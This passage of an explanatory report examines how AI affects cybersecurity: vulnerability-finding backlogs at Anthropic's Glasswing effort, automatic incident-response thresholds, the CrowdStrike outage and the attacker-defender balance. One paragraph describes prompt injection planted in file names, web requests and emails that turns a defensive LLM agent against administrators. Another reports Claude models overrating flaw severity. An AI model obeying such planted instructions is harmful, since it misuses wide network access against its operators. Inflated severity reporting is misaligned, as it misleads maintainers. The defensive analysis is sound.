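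2. A security researcher, usually from an outside firm, reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity.
3. The researcher checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the project's maintainers.
4. The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters in their project and write a patch. This took two weeks on average for serious flaws.
5. The maintainers release the patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

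The maintainers of wolfSSL have released a patch, but a company that builds the library into its routers still has to add the new version and get it onto its customers' devices.

Anthropic's counts for 2 November 2026 show where findings accumulate.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
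| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had checked only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. But Anthropic had reported over 4,000 fewer checked findings than the firms had confirmed. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates, and others were real flaws that nobody had the capacity to report.

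Adding reviewers would only move the backlog to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports directly to maintainers who ask for them. No person checks these reports first, so the maintainers have to check them themselves.

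How much work this creates depends partly on what a project counts as a vulnerability. A reviewer may confirm that a bug is real when the maintainers think no attacker could use it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that of 97 findings assessed, 85 met the criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

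Claude models also tend to overrate how serious flaws are. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude classed 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers classed only 51.3 percent that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers who can't fix every flaw at once therefore can't rely on the model's ratings to decide which to fix first.

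Delays also waste work already done. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, had warned that this would happen, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw. VulnCheck also notes that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. The gap remains unexplained, but either figure is a small part of the 5,087 findings Anthropic has reported.

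Companies can sometimes patch their own code faster. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they did not have to wait for volunteers. Somebody still has to approve each patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days. From January 2027 it plans to allow only 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A maintainer who received five such reports at once and spent two weeks on each would finish all five patches within 90 days, but only two within 30. The shorter deadline may protect users from attackers who have found the same flaw, but it could expose them if the maintainer can't patch it in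 time.

### Responses authorised in advance

Patching takes days or weeks, but an organisation may have only minutes to stop an intruder who is already inside. MalwareTech accepts that some responses should be automatic, as long as the alert is reliable and people can undo the action. Ordinary work rarely triggers alerts for password theft from a computer's memory, so security software can disconnect the computer and lock the affected accounts at once, without generative AI. If the alert was false, someone can reconnect the computer, but MalwareTech notes that a ransomware attack can't be undone.

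Locking the accounts matters as much as isolating the computer, because an intruder with a stolen password may already have moved to another machine and can continue there while the SOC cleans the first. MalwareTech finds that organisations often leave stolen passwords active because changing them could disrupt whatever depends on them.

An organisation can compare the cost of isolating a server automatically with the cost of waiting for approval. Let p be the chance that the alert is real and F the cost of isolating the server over a false alarm. Let H₁ be the harm a real attack does if the server is isolated at once, and H₂ the harm if the software waits for a person. Ignoring the cost of the person's time, and assuming that person always decides correctly, the expected losses are

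automatic = (1 − p) × F + p × H₁

waiting = p × H₂

Suppose 8 percent of a certain kind of alert on an online shop's server are real. A false alarm costs €2,000 in lost orders before someone reconnects the server. A real intruder does €10,000 of harm before an automatic isolation, or €60,000 if approval takes an hour. The expected loss per alert is then

automatic = 0.92 × €2,000 + 0.08 × €10,000 = €2,640

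waiting = 0.08 × €60,000 = €4,800

The shop should isolate the server automatically, even though the alert is false 92 percent of the time. Automatic isolation has the lower expected loss whenever

p > F / (F + H₂ − H₁)

which here is about 4 percent. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the server and the speed of approval.

| Server and wait for approval | Cost of a false alarm | Extra harm from waiting | Isolate automatically if the chance of a real attack is above |
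|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop, one hour | €2,000 | €50,000 | 4% |
| Online shop, five minutes | €2,000 | €5,000 | 29% |
| Hospital records, one hour | €200,000 | €50,000 | 80% |

The hospital should wait for a person unless the alert is very reliable. It also has to consider patients' safety, which the figures don't include. A shop with a fast night shift has less reason to automate. Frequent false alarms would cost the shop more than the table shows, because customers may not come back to a site that keeps going offline.

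Blocking an internet address for an hour or disconnecting one laptop causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Changing a password that the payroll system uses is more disruptive, because nobody can be paid until someone updates that system. Wiping a disk may destroy the organisation's data and the evidence of the attack, so a person should normally decide whether to do it.

WATTBA gives the time to detect the DIVD break-in as 15 minutes, while Symantec's analysis of DIVD's own report gives 19, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If software had isolated the helpdesk server as soon as the break-in was detected, the agent would have written only about 10 to 12 scripts at its average pace. The software would also have had to lock the administrator's Confluence and Jira accounts, in case the agent had already reached them.

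Someone has to set these rules before an attack. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* describes a proposal by Brad Medairy of Booz Allen Hamilton, a US contractor that sells AI security tools. Organisations would rehearse attacks to decide how their AI agents should respond, what limits to set and which systems to protect first. A rehearsal could show, for example, that the rule for isolating a server would also cut off the hospital's telephones.

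### When automated defence causes the damage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its detection software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not start properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The failure involved neither an attacker nor generative AI, but it shows that an automatic action is reversible only if the method for reversing it still works afterwards.

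Releasing an update in stages limits this kind of damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other customers would have waited longer for the new protection, which puts them at risk when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

AI-written changes can cause outages too. CyberScoop reports that Amazon had several outages related to AI-assisted software changes and then required senior engineers to approve such changes. The changes therefore have to wait for people again, and the engineers may still not catch the problem, since reviewers often miss hidden defects in AI-written code.

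A faulty patch may block one way of reaching a flaw but leave another open, or it may remove the flaw by disabling a feature that other programs need. An AI system that revises a patch until the tests pass can make either mistake if the tests don't cover it. The maintainers know which unusual uses of their software matter, which is partly why their review takes time.

The National Academies warn that attackers could also exploit automated decisions. If an online shop's software isolates the server whenever it detects a certain pattern, a rival could produce that pattern on the busiest shopping day. The 8 percent in the example describes past alerts, so it would no longer apply once somebody was causing false alarms on purpose. The shop could limit how often the software may isolate a server without approval, though an intruder could then use up the limit before the real attack.

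An LLM that investigates alerts is also vulnerable to prompt injection through file names, web requests and emails. An intruder could plant instructions there that make it ignore the attack or lock out the administrators. A defensive agent often has wide access to the network, so it could become a very powerful "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges. O'Brien recommends giving every agent only the privileges it needs and making a named person responsible for each of its actions.

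MalwareTech thinks defensive agents also make honest mistakes more easily than attacking ones. An attacker's agent can usually tell at once whether a step worked. A defender's agent has to work out where the intruder is, what has been taken and whether the response has succeeded, without disrupting legitimate work. Defensive agents are also slower than their marketing suggests. MalwareTech estimates that leading LLMs would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess attack data the length of his essay. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded moved to another system after 27 seconds, and a simple rule could have responded almost immediately.

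### AI beforehand, simple rules during the attack

The National Academies expect AI-enabled defences to become increasingly important, and think organisations without them would leave critical systems exposed to autonomous attacks on a scale that people can't handle. MalwareTech thinks companies selling such defences are making an untested promise, and that organisations will use them as another excuse to neglect prevention.

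They disagree less about what organisations should do. The National Academies also call for better security practices, better software and more resilient systems. They describe a future in which AI helps organisations continuously look for flaws, install patches, verify code and respond to intrusions, using a shared, up-to-date picture of their systems. This could give defenders a lasting advantage, because they can see their own networks in a way that outsiders can't. It is a long-term prospect that needs a lot of investment, and the National Academies make no formal recommendations.

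Much of that work would be prevention. An AI system could go through the town council's network records and propose which connections to allow, or help move old C code to a memory-safe language. CodeMender has already added automatic checks against memory errors to parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers exploited such an error in 2023. An LLM's slowness matters little in this work, and people can test its proposals before relying on them. A proof that code meets its specification is especially suitable, because a simple, trusted program can check it even if the system that wrote it is unreliable. People would still have to decide whether the specification is right.

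During an attack, simple rules can trigger urgent steps that people can reverse, such as isolating a computer. An LLM can gather evidence for the analysts, who decide whether to take more drastic steps. The analysts then have fewer intrusions to deal with and more time for each.

An organisation can test this arrangement by assuming that somebody has already broken in. MalwareTech suggests giving authorised testers an employee's computer and password and seeing whether they can reach what a real criminal would want. Preventive measures or automatic rules should stop them without help from the SOC. If the testers can reach the council's file servers whenever the analysts are slow to respond, the council still depends on human-led defence to protect those servers.

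## Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender

An AI tool that finds flaws for a software company can find them for a criminal too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, warns that tools developed for defence may also help attackers, sometimes in unpredictable ways. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. The idea comes from the study of war, where a common rule of thumb is that an attacking army needs three times the defender's strength to break through. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that decades of debate have not produced a consensus among scholars on whether attackers have the easier job in computer security, though many people believe they do.

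### Cost, chance of success and total harm

Part of the disagreement arises because people use the same term for different quantities. AI can change what an attack costs, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm attacks do in total, and these can move in different directions. Over a year,

total harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average harm per success

Suppose criminals spend €1 million a year attacking businesses in a small country. AI then makes attacks much cheaper, while the businesses improve their logins, backups and network segmentation.

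| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | €1,000 | €10 |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 1% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average harm per success | €100,000 | €5,000 |
| Total harm | €10 million | €5 million |

Whether AI has helped attackers or defenders depends on the measure. Attacks are cheaper and have more victims, but each attempt is less likely to succeed, and the country loses half as much money to them as before.

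Even the cost of an attack is hard to establish. Lohn mentions published estimates that differ by a factor of a million. He also counts inconvenience, such as remembering thirty passwords, as a cost of defence. He doubts that a single definition of the balance between attack and defence is feasible, and thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI will shift it.

### Advantages claimed for each side

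Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The arguments that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence seem to conflict, but both can be true at different stages of an attack. If a company has 200 entry points and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But an intruder who gets in still has to pass every barrier between that entry point and the company's data. CSIS notes that many of the most damaging exploits Claude Mythos Preview built chained several flaws together, and that each link gives defenders a chance to discover the attacker.

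Attackers can also choose their victims and their timing, and if an exploit crashes one server, they can try another. Defenders such as banks lose time testing a patch before they install it, because a faulty patch could crash their payment systems.

Defenders own the code, so a software company can search a program for flaws before releasing it, when outsiders normally can't examine it. Each fix then protects everyone who installs it, while attackers have to break into each organisation separately. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Swire that even public knowledge of software code helps defenders more than hackers, whereas an army gains little by publishing the location of its land mines. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them.

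Defenders also know their own networks and can set traps in them. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports a study by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as files of fake login details, 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. In a study by Ensign InfoSecurity, all ten models tested broke into a practice system, but at least half had trouble stealing login details and moving between systems consistently. Horizon3's chief executive says good decoys and a fast response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", though he accepts that a capable attacker may recognise decoys. His claim is probably too optimistic, because attackers can adapt once decoys become common.

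### What happens when both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attacker and defender changes as both sides invest more. It compares investing in defence to building a wall along a border. If the wall covers only half the border, the attacker can go round it. Covering the whole border costs twice as much but makes the wall far more than twice as effective.

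They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which here means flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and both search at random, the expected number is

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 20, the defender has missed 80% of the flaws, so the attacker has 20 × 80/100 = 16 zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 80, the attacker has 16 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more to use. Eventually the defender has found nearly everything and the attacker has little left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

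The simple version assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws, and that each side's findings are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that reasonable changes to these assumptions leave the basic pattern intact. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. They suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than human researchers do, so AI could help defenders in this way even before anyone has found most of the flaws. The sharp rise in duplicate findings in Anthropic's ledger is consistent with this, although the backlog also gave other people more time to find the same flaws.

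A large system could spend a long time in the phase that favours attackers. If it has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, they will share only about one, leaving the attacker with about 99 zero-days. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, used similar reasoning to argue that defenders' searches for flaws do little to deprive attackers of zero-days. The theory doesn't apply to every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect attackers to keep gaining when both sides add missiles, because defenders probably can't block every path to a target. They left phishing for later work, and a defender probably could never block every way of deceiving an employee.

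### What happens when fixes aren't installed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw stops counting once the defender finds it. This makes sense for zero-days, but an organisation remains vulnerable until it installs the fix. Adding a term to the formula can show how much this matters. The extended formula is an illustration and does not come from their article or any other published work.

Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. If only the attackers find a flaw, every system is exposed. If both find it, the vendor releases a fix, but a share u of systems stays unpatched. Weighted by the share of systems exposed, the number of flaws open to attack is

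open flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p) + 100 × u × p²

The table gives the result as both sides get better at finding flaws.

| Share of systems unpatched (u) | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 30 | 28.8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 37.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |

When everyone installs every fix, the number rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. When half the systems stay unpatched, it rises from 18 at p = 0.2 to 48 at p = 0.8 and never falls. The peak is at p = 1 / (2(1 − u)), where u is the share of systems left unpatched, and it reaches p = 1 when u is 0.5. So if at least half the systems stay unpatched, improving the tools on both sides always helps attackers, because defenders benefit from finding more flaws only if people install the fixes.

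The illustration leaves out several factors, some of which favour attackers. Attackers can study a patch to learn about a flaw they hadn't found. If they did this with every fix, the number at p = 0.8 and u = 0.5 would be 56 instead of 48. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. On the other hand, u shrinks as operators install the fixes, and defenders and attackers may find the same flaws more often than they would by chance.

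The calculation also assumes that both sides have equally good tools. If defenders found 80 percent of 100 flaws and attackers found 20 percent, attackers would have 4 left to use once every fix was installed. If the percentages were reversed, they would have 64. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access to the most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Finally, the illustration treats all flaws as equally dangerous and ignores attacks that need no software flaw. CSIS cites Palo Alto Networks' finding that identity-related weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, played a material role in almost 90 percent of the company's investigations. Finding and fixing more software flaws would do little to address these weaknesses.

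### Google's counts of disclosed and exploited flaws

Figures from Google allow a rough test of the theory. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It saw them exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

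ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so exploited n-days increased much faster than zero-days, even allowing for rounding. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploits because this is easier than finding new flaws.

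This is roughly what the illustration predicts when many systems stay unpatched. The number of zero-days changes fairly little, while attacks on flaws that already have a fix keep growing. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. A group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. The defenders' discovery helped attackers wherever the fix was missing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) notes that Google considers such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend.

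The fit is weak evidence, though, because attackers might have turned to n-days for other reasons, and nobody knows what share of all flaws either side has found. It is also unclear whether zero-days are levelling off. Google counted 22 in August, twice the year's monthly average of 11. At that average, 2026 would end with about 132. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) puts the usual yearly total since the pandemic at 60 to 100. But Google warns that vendors' release schedules and individual campaigns can easily change such small numbers.

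A second count also shows disclosures growing faster than exploitation. Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found disclosures of high-severity and critical flaws had doubled in a year, while newly exploited flaws had risen by up to 40 percent.

These figures don't measure harm. More disclosures may be good news, since defenders then know about the flaws, but they may also mean very little. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* explains that automatic numbering inflates the total. The kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system, accounted for about 5,000 numbered flaws, and Google saw no zero-day attacks on any of them. Cloud companies, however, often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a number, so the total omits those flaws.

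A count of exploited flaws includes each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one organisation or thousands. The PaperCut campaign relied on flaws in a single product, yet Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that it affected 395 organisations. The count also omits undetected attacks. A better test of whether AI favours attackers would track the number of victims and their losses over several years, and compare them with how much each side spent.

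### Forecasts

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because defensive work is harder to speed up, though defenders could gain a lasting advantage later. Restricting access to the most capable models might give defenders more time, but the Academies doubt this would last, because similar models will spread around the world.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more pessimistic. He thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In the same September article, Martin notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable observed rise in attacks, which counted against the most alarming predictions at the time. The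 NCSC has since investigated several incidents involving autonomous tools, though these don't show how fast the total is growing.

Some people who sell security products are more hopeful. deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that code will become harder to exploit than ever once companies build AI into software development, though he too expects a risky transition first. Galina Antova, whose start-up Kai sells autonomous defence, told Alspach (2026), in *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months*, that defenders could gain a permanent advantage in that time if they invest in working faster. Her timetable is hard to believe given that Project Glasswing's participants and Anthropic had patched only about 7 percent of the flaws they found.

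*Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, argues that AI is already making people safer. AI tools found the PHP flaws in October 2026 and one in Java less than a month later, which gave operators a chance to install fixes. But somebody tried to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches came out, so the discovery didn't keep attackers from learning about them.

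These forecasts disagree less than they seem to. Even Antova thinks attackers have the advantage for now. The optimistic forecasts are mostly about finding flaws and writing better code, while the more pessimistic ones are mostly about getting fixes and defences installed in organisations. AI has improved the search for flaws much faster than it has improved the installation of fixes, so the evidence that attackers have the advantage now is stronger than the evidence that defenders will soon gain it.

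### Who gains and who loses

The balance between attacker and defender differs greatly between organisations. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish leading-edge organisations, which invest heavily in security and can change quickly, from trailing-edge ones, which depend on old software and have few security staff. They argue that theories such as Garfinkel and Dafoe's assume that defenders respond when attackers invest more, but that many companies don't.

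Large software vendors benefit most clearly from AI because they have the code, the staff and often early access to the best models. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 in the same update a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as the previous July. A browser can install its own updates, so its users benefit with little effort. But a company that runs Oracle's software on its own servers may have to test a much larger update before installing it. Patching quickly has risks even for well-resourced organisations. The Cato Institute attributes outages at banks and the US National Security Agency in November to a rapid succession of security patches.

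Cheap attacks particularly threaten small organisations that used not to be worth attacking. If an attack on a small firm has a 10 percent chance of earning €500, it is worth €50 on average, so no criminal would spend €1,000 on it, but many might spend €10. Murphy and Stone think neglecting security was often reasonable when attacks needed scarce human experts, but that AI will make it a bad decision. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. They expect many firms to invest in security only after serious damage. Customers bear some of the harm when their data is stolen, so firms have less reason to prevent the theft.

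A small firm can share a large vendor's advantage by renting its email and file storage from a provider that installs fixes itself. This moves the firm closer to the top row of the table of unpatched systems, at least for those services. The firm is still responsible for any old or custom-built software it runs, and it becomes more dependent on the provider.

The bottom row covers owners of equipment that can't be updated. Defenders may find every flaw in an old factory controller and still be unable to fix any of them, while better tools let attackers find more. Attacks on physical equipment can also cause costly damage. Eurasia Review describes attacks on refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets in October 2026, and then at more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries. The attackers set some controllers to extreme temperatures, which spoiled food. There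 is no public evidence that AI was involved, and nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in.

France's incident response agency advised owners to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet and restore remote access only through protected networks. A supermarket can do this without waiting for an update from the manufacturer. Doing so leaves any flaws in place but makes them much harder for an attacker to reach, however good the attacker's tools are.
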